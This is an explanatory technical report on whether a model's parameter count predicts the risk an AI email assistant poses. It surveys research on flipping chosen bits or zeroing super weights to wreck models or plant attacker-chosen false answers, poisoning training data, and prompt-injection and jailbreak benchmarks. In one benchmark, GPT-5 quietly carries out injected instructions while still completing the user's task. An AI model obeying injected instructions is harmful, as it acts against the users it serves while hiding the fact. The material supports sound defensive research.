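The most direct way to turn a parameter count into a risk estimate is to treat each parameter as a part that can fail and assume that any one failure brings down the whole model. In a fault tree, all the parameters would sit under a single OR gate, an arrangement engineers call a series system. For the inbox assistant's main model to fail less than once in 10,000 trials, each of its 70 billion parameters would have to fail less than about once in 700 trillion. If each failed once in a billion trials, an average of about 70 would fail in each trial, and the model would almost never work.

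A series system fails if it loses any one component. Neural networks tolerate far more damage, because each output depends on sums over many weights, most of which contribute little. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could delete 30–50% of a model's weights without retraining it. They deleted the weights closest to zero, so a model could not necessarily lose an arbitrary third of its weights.

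### Random faults in memory

Memory faults are a harder test because they affect important and unimportant weights alike. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and a fault can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Liu and Chen (*Rotated Robustness*, 2026) simulated such faults in OPT-125M, a small and fairly old language model with 125 million parameters. In each of 500 trials, every bit in the model's main weight matrices had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. They counted a trial as catastrophic if the model's perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went above 100. This happened in 26 trials (5.2%). Perplexity reached 6,442 in the worst trial but stayed close to normal in most.

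The matrices hold about 85 million weights of eight bits each, so a typical trial flipped around 200,000 bits. A series system would have failed in all 500 trials. In the collapses that Liu and Chen traced, a single flipped bit could reproduce the collapse, so accumulated damage did not seem to be the cause. If a single bit caused each of the 26 collapses, the failure rate implies roughly 180 critical bits out of 680 million. The number would be lower if some collapses needed several faults at once.

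The traced critical faults all affected weights that multiply the same activation. Its value reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The immediate effect of a weight error is proportional to the activation the weight multiplies, so the same fault had at least 30 times as much effect in these weights as in those that multiply most of the neighbours.

Liu and Chen's defence spreads large activations over many dimensions and adjusts the weights to match, so that each layer computes the same result apart from rounding. For example, a pair of activations (a, 0) becomes (a/√2, a/√2), and a value of 6 spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions would shrink to about 0.19. None of the protected models collapsed in tests of 1,000 random trials, and reproducing a known one-bit collapse took thousands of bit changes. The defence added less than 0.6% to storage and slowed the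 models by between 0.5% and 14%, depending on the model and the stage of processing. It covers only the main weight matrices, so a fault in one of the scale factors that convert stored integers back into weights could still affect a whole group of weights.

### Chosen bits

An attacker would look for critical bits rather than rely on random faults. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters. When the models used 16-bit weights, flipping one chosen bit was enough to push each model below chance on two tests. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%, their accuracy fell from between 53% and 77% to zero, presumably because they no longer produced usable answers. When attacks were limited to 8-bit weights, one bit was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three required between three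 and seven bits.

The table shows how many bits the researchers found where flipping that bit alone could lower a model's exam score below chance. They checked only a short list of candidates, so the true numbers may be higher.

| Model | Parameters | Critical bits found, 16-bit weights | Critical bits found, 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 15 | 2 |
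| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 38 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 52 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 22 | none |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 40 | 2 |

The smallest model has the most critical bits in the 16-bit column, but there is no clear trend with size. The number format matters much more than size. An 8-bit weight can take only a narrow range of values, which limits the harm from flipping one bit.

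Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, compared flipping chosen bits in stored model files with flipping random ones. Average accuracy was 5.2% after flips chosen to make a model produce harmful text, and 57.3% after random flips. They used only 15 random bits, far too few to rule out rare critical ones. Flipping bits in a file's header or metadata reduced accuracy to zero, probably because software could no longer read the file. Those bits don't belong to any parameter, so a parameter count would leave them out. Yan and colleagues also report that smaller models were more susceptible, the opposite of what one would expect of a series system.

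A model that suddenly produces nonsense is easy to notice, but bit flips can also cause narrower errors. In *TFL* (2026), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan used fewer than 50 bit flips to make models give false answers chosen by the attacker to particular questions, with much less effect on unrelated ones. A similar attack might make the inbox assistant give customers the wrong bank details while it handles the rest of the mail normally. The company's usual accuracy tests could easily miss this.

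### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found individual weights that a whole model depends on. Setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero cut its average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and made it write gibberish. When they instead zeroed 7,000 other very large weights, accuracy fell only to 69.2%. None of the models they examined had more than six of these "super weights".

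A super weight produces one enormous activation that persists through the later layers, and it lowers the probability of common words such as "the". When Yu and colleagues gave Llama-7B the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9%. Restoring the activation by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

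Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five became drastically worse at predicting text. They then zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. This shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The second five models may still have super weights that the researchers didn't zero.

The positions seem to be stable. In one small model, Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine weights stood out on all 1,000 passages they tried. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same places after developers had trained a model to follow instructions. Because the inbox assistant's filter and main model share a base model, a single list of critical weights would probably apply to both, and an attacker could use that list.

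Larger parts of a model also differ in importance. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are pivotal.

A super weight is still an odd thing to count as a component, because it does little by itself. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the most important weights in a small model and froze the rest, its accuracy fell from about 61% to roughly 25%, the level of chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once. Other weights can also compensate for the loss of a super weight. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes a small patch that recovered about 93% of the performance lost by deleting one. The patch worked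 through a new mechanism spread over many weights rather than by restoring the old value.

A short list of critical weights could still be useful to the company. A program could compare half a dozen weights in memory with a trusted copy every few seconds using almost no computation, whereas comparing all 70 billion that often would take a lot. This would catch some of the faults most likely to wreck the model. It would probably miss a targeted change to a few answers, because such a change might not involve any weight on the list, so the company would still need to check the whole model occasionally.

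### Who can reach the weights

All these experiments assume that something can change the weights. Radiation or low voltage can cause random memory faults, but causing faults deliberately requires much more access. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues assume the attacker has the model's full parameters and can run programs on the same machine. They say error-correcting memory and other built-in protections are only partly effective, because researchers have found ways around them. If the company rents the model from a provider, the provider has to deal with most of this risk.

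Someone who can edit the stored file, such as an insider or a dishonest supplier, can corrupt the weights without causing a memory fault. If the company compared the hash recommended in the G7 guidance with a trusted value before loading the model, that check would reveal an altered file, but not a bit that flipped in memory afterwards.

Poisoned training data changes weights through the normal training process. The finished file still matches its hash because it is exactly what the developer produced. This attack usually requires access to the training process, which Guo and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases. But if the company retrains the inbox assistant on its own mail, strangers will have written some of the training data, and the company would need to check which emails it used.

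A stranger who only sends an email to the finished assistant can't change its weights, but a prompt injection in that email can still succeed with all 70 billion parameters intact. This is why the parameter count didn't affect the assistant's score in the route calculation.

### Model size and attacks through text

The newest studies find no consistent relation between a model's size and how easily it can be attacked through text, even though larger models may have learned more behaviours that an attacker can use. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 40 computing tasks, such as debugging and organising files, and hid malicious instructions in what the models read during the tasks. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. The table compares models of different sizes within three families.

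| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3 billion parameters: 29.9% | 8 billion parameters: 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion parameters: 18.7% | 27 billion parameters: 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion parameters: 20.9% | 32 billion parameters: 25.7% |

The larger model did better in two families and worse in the third, where attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as a legitimate part of its task and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's request in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

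Changes outside the model had larger effects than any difference in the table. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, telling five models to ignore injected instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models in two other front ends, 22% still worked. This fits Han's finding that front-end software greatly affects how often attacks succeed.

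Other recent results are just as mixed. *JailBound* (2026) tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. The most vulnerable models in three families were mid-sized, with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters. In *RIPA* (2026), which tested models that control robots, a 70-billion-parameter Llama obeyed all three types of injected instruction in all 100 runs of each, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama always resisted one type. The two models also differed in their training, so the paper treats this only as evidence that size alone doesn't make a model robust.

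*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that larger models were more vulnerable when defences were weak, and suggests this may be because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. That explanation is plausible, but the paper's example of a larger model has only 3 billion parameters.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. One of their two model families, Pythia, uses consistent training across a wide range of sizes. They trained the models to classify text and then searched for short strings that would make them answer wrongly. On film reviews, attacks worked almost every time on a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time on one with about 12 billion. On spam detection, however, attacks worked better against a model with 6.7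 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

The benefit of size was clearer when the researchers trained models on examples of attacks. Larger models learned more from each example, although training them took more computing power. Attackers still had the advantage at every size, since attacks became more successful when both sides doubled their computing power. But this advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with large enough models. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the largest model they tested, which had 14 billion parameters.

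### Why a robust fit may need more parameters

There is also a theoretical reason to think size can help. Fitting n training examples usually takes about n parameters, much as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions in each input. In a smooth model, a small change to the input can't change the output much, so attacks that rely on such changes are harder.

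They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. Leaving out logarithmic factors and terms for noise, a model with p parameters that fits the data must have

L ≥ √(nd/p).

With a million examples of 100 dimensions each, a model with a million parameters has an L of at least about 10. A model with 100 million parameters could have an L as low as about 1.

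The proof starts with one fixed function and n examples with random labels. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to fit a mixture of different labels. The chance that it fits all n is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This bound is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

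The theorem requires noisy labels, a fit with error below the noise level, and parameters that aren't extremely large. The data must also come from a distribution on which smooth functions stay close to their average. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the theorem to a wider class of distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker bound, √(n/p), for any data within a bounded space. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), researchers have also extended the theorem from squared error to the losses commonly used in classification.

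Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with earlier experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Their formula requires between 1 million and 10 million parameters, depending on the images' effective dimension, whereas the older rule of one parameter per example requires only tens of thousands. They call this comparison highly speculative, partly because the effective dimension is a guess.

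Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites a type of model that stays vulnerable at every size, and Wu and colleagues proved that in the worst case no model of any size can fit the data smoothly once there are too many examples for the dimension. Bubeck and Sellke note that developers could avoid the parameter requirement by stopping training before the model fits the noise. Large language models don't memorise most of their training text, so it's unclear how far Bubeck and Sellke's theorem applies to them. But the theorem gives the company no reason to expect that replacing its 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one would make the assistant safer.

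### Control through activations

The number of internal dimensions that an attacker can alter is a better guide to the attacker's control. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the activations for the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's input. The aim was to dictate exactly which tokens the model would write next. The longest output that an attacker could dictate about half the time was

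t = κfa,

where a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of their dimensions that the attacker can alter, and κ is a constant measured for each model.

In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 512 dimensions per token, κ was about 24, so the activations for one input token could determine about 24 output tokens. In one with 2.8 billion parameters and 2,560 dimensions, κ was about 105. The larger model had 40 times as many parameters but five times as many dimensions, and it gave the attacker a little over four times as much control. If this pattern held for larger models, moving from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70-billion-parameter version would roughly double the attacker's control, because the larger model has twice as many dimensions per token.

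The pattern has exceptions. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had a κ of 128, higher than the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia's. Phi-1, a Microsoft model with the same number of dimensions as the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, had a κ of only 43. Differences in training may therefore matter as much as the number of dimensions.

Ordinary text gives an attacker much less control than activations do. In the 70-million-parameter model, Fort needed about eight input tokens to dictate one output token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives an attacker about 16 bits of control, while setting 512 activations of 16 bits each gives 8,192. After allowing for the difference in dimensions, Fort found that the two kinds of attack were equally strong to within a factor of two.

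Strangers who email the inbox assistant can choose only the text, but some systems let outsiders influence activations more directly. Fort's examples are retrieval systems that insert documents as activations and models that convert images into activations. If the company switched to a model that reads image attachments, strangers would gain many more adjustable inputs, even if the new model had the same number of parameters. But they would control the activations only through the pixels, so Fort's figures would probably overstate what they could do.

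## Experiments on features and circuits

Fort's attacks adjusted a model's activations, and they worked without anyone knowing what the activations meant. Interpretability researchers try to break these activations down into features that a person could name. With a complete list of features and the circuits that connect them, an analyst could inspect the inbox assistant's model much as an engineer inspects a machine. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, partly because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

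### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer of the inbox assistant's model had only two dimensions but had to store three features: the email looks suspicious, it mentions an invoice, and it is polite. Two features could lie at right angles, and neither would affect the other. A third doesn't fit, so the fairest arrangement spaces the three directions 120 degrees apart:

suspicious = (1, 0), invoice = (−0.5, 0.87), polite = (−0.5, −0.87).

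A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. When only the suspicious feature is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The readings are 1 for suspicious and −0.5 for each of the others. If the network treats negative readings as zero, all three readings are correct.

If the suspicious email also mentions an invoice, the activation becomes (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for suspicious drops to 0.5. If the email is polite as well, the three directions cancel to (0, 0), and every reading is zero.

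This would hardly matter in ordinary mail. If each feature is active in 1% of emails, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 3 emails in 10,000. The network can therefore represent an extra feature and rarely make a mistake as a result. But an attacker can make the features coincide in every email, for example by writing politely about an invoice.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from the overlapping ones. In the standard form, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* sets out, an encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

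f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂, while σ is a fixed function that removes negative values. The aim is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. S(f) grows when many features are active at once, and λ sets its weight. After training, each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, which researchers usually name by reading passages that activate it.

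An autoencoder with three entries could recover the three directions in the email example, but nobody knows the right number of entries for a real model.

### A list with no fixed length

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. The researchers tested the last two properties, mainly on GPT-2 Small, an old language model, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

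One test of completeness was to copy entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries made the smaller dictionary better at rebuilding activations, so it must have been missing information. Others made it worse, because they duplicated information it already represented. A larger dictionary therefore contains some new features and some that redivide old ones, and its length doesn't show how many there are of each.

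Larger dictionaries can also merge features that were separate. In the paper's example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape, so that two are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for every combination, so that only one is active. The penalty on active features favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" is hardly more basic than "blue" or "square". When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had found, an entry for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

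Sparse autoencoders also don't find a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data, changing only the random starting values. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries to make the overall match as close as possible. A feature counted as shared if the paired entries had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, where 1 means identical directions.

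On Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, the two runs shared 30% of their features. Merging the two lists and removing duplicates would leave about 223,000 entries. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the runs shared 42%. Across nine runs on that model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so an analyst couldn't discard them as noise. The features that were active most often tended to appear in every run, and the rarest in only one. This is a problem for security work, because a feature that represents an unusual kind of attack would probably be rare.

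Some of the instability comes from the choice of method. Autoencoders with an older sparsity penalty agreed more often, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries. Longer training also helped. But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, so the company couldn't get a settled list just by training a larger dictionary.

### How much behaviour the parts explain

To trace a circuit, researchers need to know how features affect later ones, as well as what each feature represents. Many use transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a calculation instead of reconstructing an activation. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP block (the part of each layer that contains the neurons) and predicts the block's output from a few active features. Researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the model's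 answer, and draw the result as a graph.

The graph's accuracy depends on how well the transcoders imitate the original model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests this imitation on a four-layer model by replacing all four MLP blocks with transcoders at once. Some of the transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. Each kind did fairly well under the conditions it was trained for, but the loss of accuracy was 3 to 20 times as great when the conditions were switched.

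They concluded that transcoders trained on already faulty activations had learned to correct each other's errors, which the blocks in the original model don't do. A circuit drawn from such transcoders could partly describe those corrections. Transcoders trained on one layer at a time were more stable, but they also lost accuracy when all four were inserted together.

The paper's own method divides the parameters instead. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to one other. The pieces that aren't needed to process a given text must be removable in any combination, so the method searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage and adjusts the pieces to reduce that damage.

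The method allowed for up to 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed per token. To measure how much of the model's behaviour these pieces explain, the researchers compared the reduced model with the original at earlier stages of training. A score of 27% means that the reduced model predicts text only as well as the original did after 27% of its training.

| Pieces left in the model | Prediction loss | Share of training recovered |
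|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every piece with any importance for the text | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small differences between the losses matter because, late in training, a model needs a lot of computing to improve its predictions even slightly. The only similar figure the researchers could find came from an autoencoder with 16 million entries, which recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that such comparisons between models are rough.

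The method solves the problem of the growing list. When its capacity was varied eightfold, the number of pieces in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their entries. The difference arises because the method requires unneeded pieces to be removable in any combination. If it split one calculation into many narrow copies, switching the unneeded copies back on would repeat the calculation and spoil the output.

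But different runs found different pieces. On average, a piece's directions had a similarity of about 0.5 to those of its closest match in another run. Untrained pieces scored about 0.13, and transcoders trained layer by layer scored 0.81. The number of pieces is therefore repeatable, although the pieces themselves are not very repeatable. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally faithful divisions, in which case refining the method would not produce a single correct one.

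These experiments used a model with 67 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the inbox assistant's model has. In larger models, results on narrow behaviours are easier to obtain, because researchers don't have to explain everything else the model does. Arora and colleagues, for example, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

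### The return of the neuron

Arora and colleagues got that result without training a dictionary, which would have surprised most researchers a few years earlier. In 2023, Anthropic had concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field moved on to autoencoders. The most famous evidence against using neurons as units was a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cats and cars.

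Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped produce some of this evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Nearly all the neurons in the last layer of that model had seemed unintelligible. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

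Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Jobs that had looked unrelated often arose as the neuron developed during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

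The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count, and Cammarata treats it as a rough guide. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Both figures could be right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them produce an answer.

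Two pieces of work in November gave the argument more support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added the name John for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

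Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each piece of text, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. An auditor could use such passages to test a neuron, but they also show that deliberately written inputs can push activations beyond the range seen in ordinary data.

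The earlier figures on switching neurons off all came from only one model. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so a larger model may still give an analyst more to follow.

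Counting neurons would at least give a definite number for the inbox assistant. If its model has the same layout as Llama 3.1 70B, it has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, or about 2.3 million neurons and 4.6 million poles. If Cammarata's rates held for it, between 92,000 and 184,000 poles would remain unexplained. Attackers could look for weaknesses among these, but they could also use neurons whose function is clear, since the assistant has to recognize a request to send an email.

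### Interference and adversarial examples

The email example suggests that overlap between features could be a weakness in itself. An attacker could hide a suspicious email by activating two harmless features, without changing the suspicious feature. Two studies have tested whether this overlap explains adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make a model make a mistake.

The reading for a feature j includes a little of every other active feature:

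reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every i other than j.

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. Small overlaps add up. If an attacker activates 100 features at strength 0.2, and each overlaps the target feature by 0.05, the target's reading rises by 1, as if the target feature were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then rebuild them. Networks store more features when each one is rarely active, so the researchers controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features appeared in the data. They trained 30 networks, then altered the inputs by up to 10% of the average input size to cause as much error as possible. Networks with more features per dimension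 were generally easier to disrupt.

They also ran the experiment in reverse by training networks on adversarial examples. The networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the networks they examined most closely, the average overlap was about twice as high without this training.

The number of features didn't fully explain vulnerability, though. Vulnerability dropped sharply at the point where networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Networks trained on attacks were also often more robust than others with the same number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements are safer than others. If so, two models with the same number of features could differ a lot in how easy they are to attack, and an analyst would need to know how the features overlap as well as how many there are.

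Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether the overlaps predict the attack itself. Their networks compressed the evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions, then had to pick the class with the most evidence. Because the researchers could see the direction for each class, they could work out the most effective attack in advance. It changes each input in proportion to how far that input's direction points away from the right class and towards the wrong one.

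A standard attack search that made no use of this theory found attacks with a similarity of 0.97 to the predicted ones for 6 classes in 2 dimensions. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92, compared with about zero for random changes. Attacks on one network also worked on others with similarly arranged features, and their success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more alike.

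This would matter for the inbox assistant, because its filter and main model share a base model and so probably have similar overlaps. That could be one reason an email fools both. But the evidence is from toy networks and image classifiers, where an attacker can adjust every input slightly, while a stranger writing an email has to choose whole words.

Evidence from realistic networks is weaker in both studies. Stevinson and colleagues found attacks with the predicted structure in image classifiers, but they had modified most of these classifiers to force features together. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a substitute. The error was lower for the more robust versions, as they expected,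 but training against attacks might simplify a network's activations for other reasons.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody has a way to change the amount of superposition in a real model and see whether its robustness changes. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as "a sufficient (though not necessary) condition" for adversarial vulnerability, so a model without superposition could still have other weaknesses.

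Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both these results and the case for neurons could be right, even though Cammarata thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for confusing neurons. Linsefors expects little superposition among the neurons but a lot in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Llama 3 8B, for instance, has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream for each token, which it must use at the end to choose among more than 128,000 possible tokens. If Linsefors is right, each neuron could have a clear function and still receive misleading input.

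### What an engineer would ask of a component

The table gives a rough score for how well the parts of a neural network meet the requirements of an engineer's parts list. A pump on such a list is the same pump in every drawing, its pipes connect at known points, the engineer can predict what happens if it stops, and the list includes everything else in the plant.

| Unit | Stable identity | Known interface | Predictable effect when removed | Complete list |
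|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | Poor | Partial | Partial | No |
| Parameter pieces | Stable count, unstable pieces | Good | Good except in the worst combinations | Nearly, in one small model |
| Neurons | Good | Good for one neuron alone | Partial | Only for MLP blocks |
| Circuits | Poor | Partial | Good for a few narrow behaviours | No |

Neurons are the easiest components to identify because the architecture fixes their number and position. Two analysts who look up the same neuron in the same file will find the same thing. Retraining the model could change what the neuron does, but analysts could still find it in the same place. The architecture does not fix circuits in this way, so two analysts could trace the same behaviour and disagree about where the circuit ends. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), an essay on a research forum, argues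 that researchers still lack a clear account of what a circuit is, and that the confusion really comes from many questions that look like details of definition.

A neuron also has a simple interface. It reads from the residual stream and adds one fixed vector back, scaled by its activation. It is much harder to tell which later parts of the model this vector affects. Researchers can calculate the connection between any two features from the model's weights, but because features overlap, some strong connections have no useful function. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call these interference weights and study them in a one-layer model. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many of the connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. An unusual input might still activate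 both features.

The results on removal are mixed. Researchers can change one grammatical behaviour by switching off a small set of neurons, and the team that divided the parameters could edit by hand how their small model predicted emotions. Facts are harder to isolate, according to Shone and Dunlap (2026), because a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead.

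Even pieces that look unnecessary may matter in combination. In the four-layer model, the researchers searched for the most harmful way to remove pieces that didn't seem necessary for processing a given text. After 20 steps of searching, the model's predictions differed moderately from the original's, scoring 0.83 on a measure where zero means no difference. After 320 steps, the score was 40. The researchers don't think complete resistance to such a search would be desirable, but an engineer removing parts marked as unused would expect the predictions to change less.

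The effect of adding a feature can be just as hard to predict. Researchers often steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, assuming that more of the direction means more of the feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on its strength. Hewitt also found two directions that each steered the model towards one task, but towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt constructed these cases deliberately, so they may be rare among the features that autoencoders find, but they show that the assumption does not hold in general. If the company suppressed a feature that seemed to make the inbox assistant obey strangers, it would have to test the whole assistant again at the exact strength it planned to use.

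A list of neurons is incomplete because it covers the MLP blocks but leaves out the attention layers, which move information between parts of the text. Those layers carry an instruction in an email to the point where the model writes its reply. The parameter pieces cover attention too, but only in a very small model, and one piece is often spread over several of the layer's standard subunits.

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to decompose models fully into their parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team has shifted over the past year towards work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey gives urgency as a main reason, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The shift makes a complete parts list for a large model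 less likely in the near future, though it isn't evidence that full decomposition is impossible.

Several of these jobs don't need a complete list. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model through further training. A company could use such detectors as alarms without knowing what all the other neurons do.

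### Guarantees and rare failures

Because an alarm can fail, some researchers have also tried to use a model's internals to prove that the model behaves correctly or to estimate how often it will fail. Either result would help with the problem in the fault tree, where showing that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000 took 30,000 trials without a failure.

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of small models trained to pick the largest number from a short list. The simplest proof involves running the model on every possible input. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which a computer can handle. For an email of 100 tokens, with 128,000 possible tokens at each position, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible inputs.

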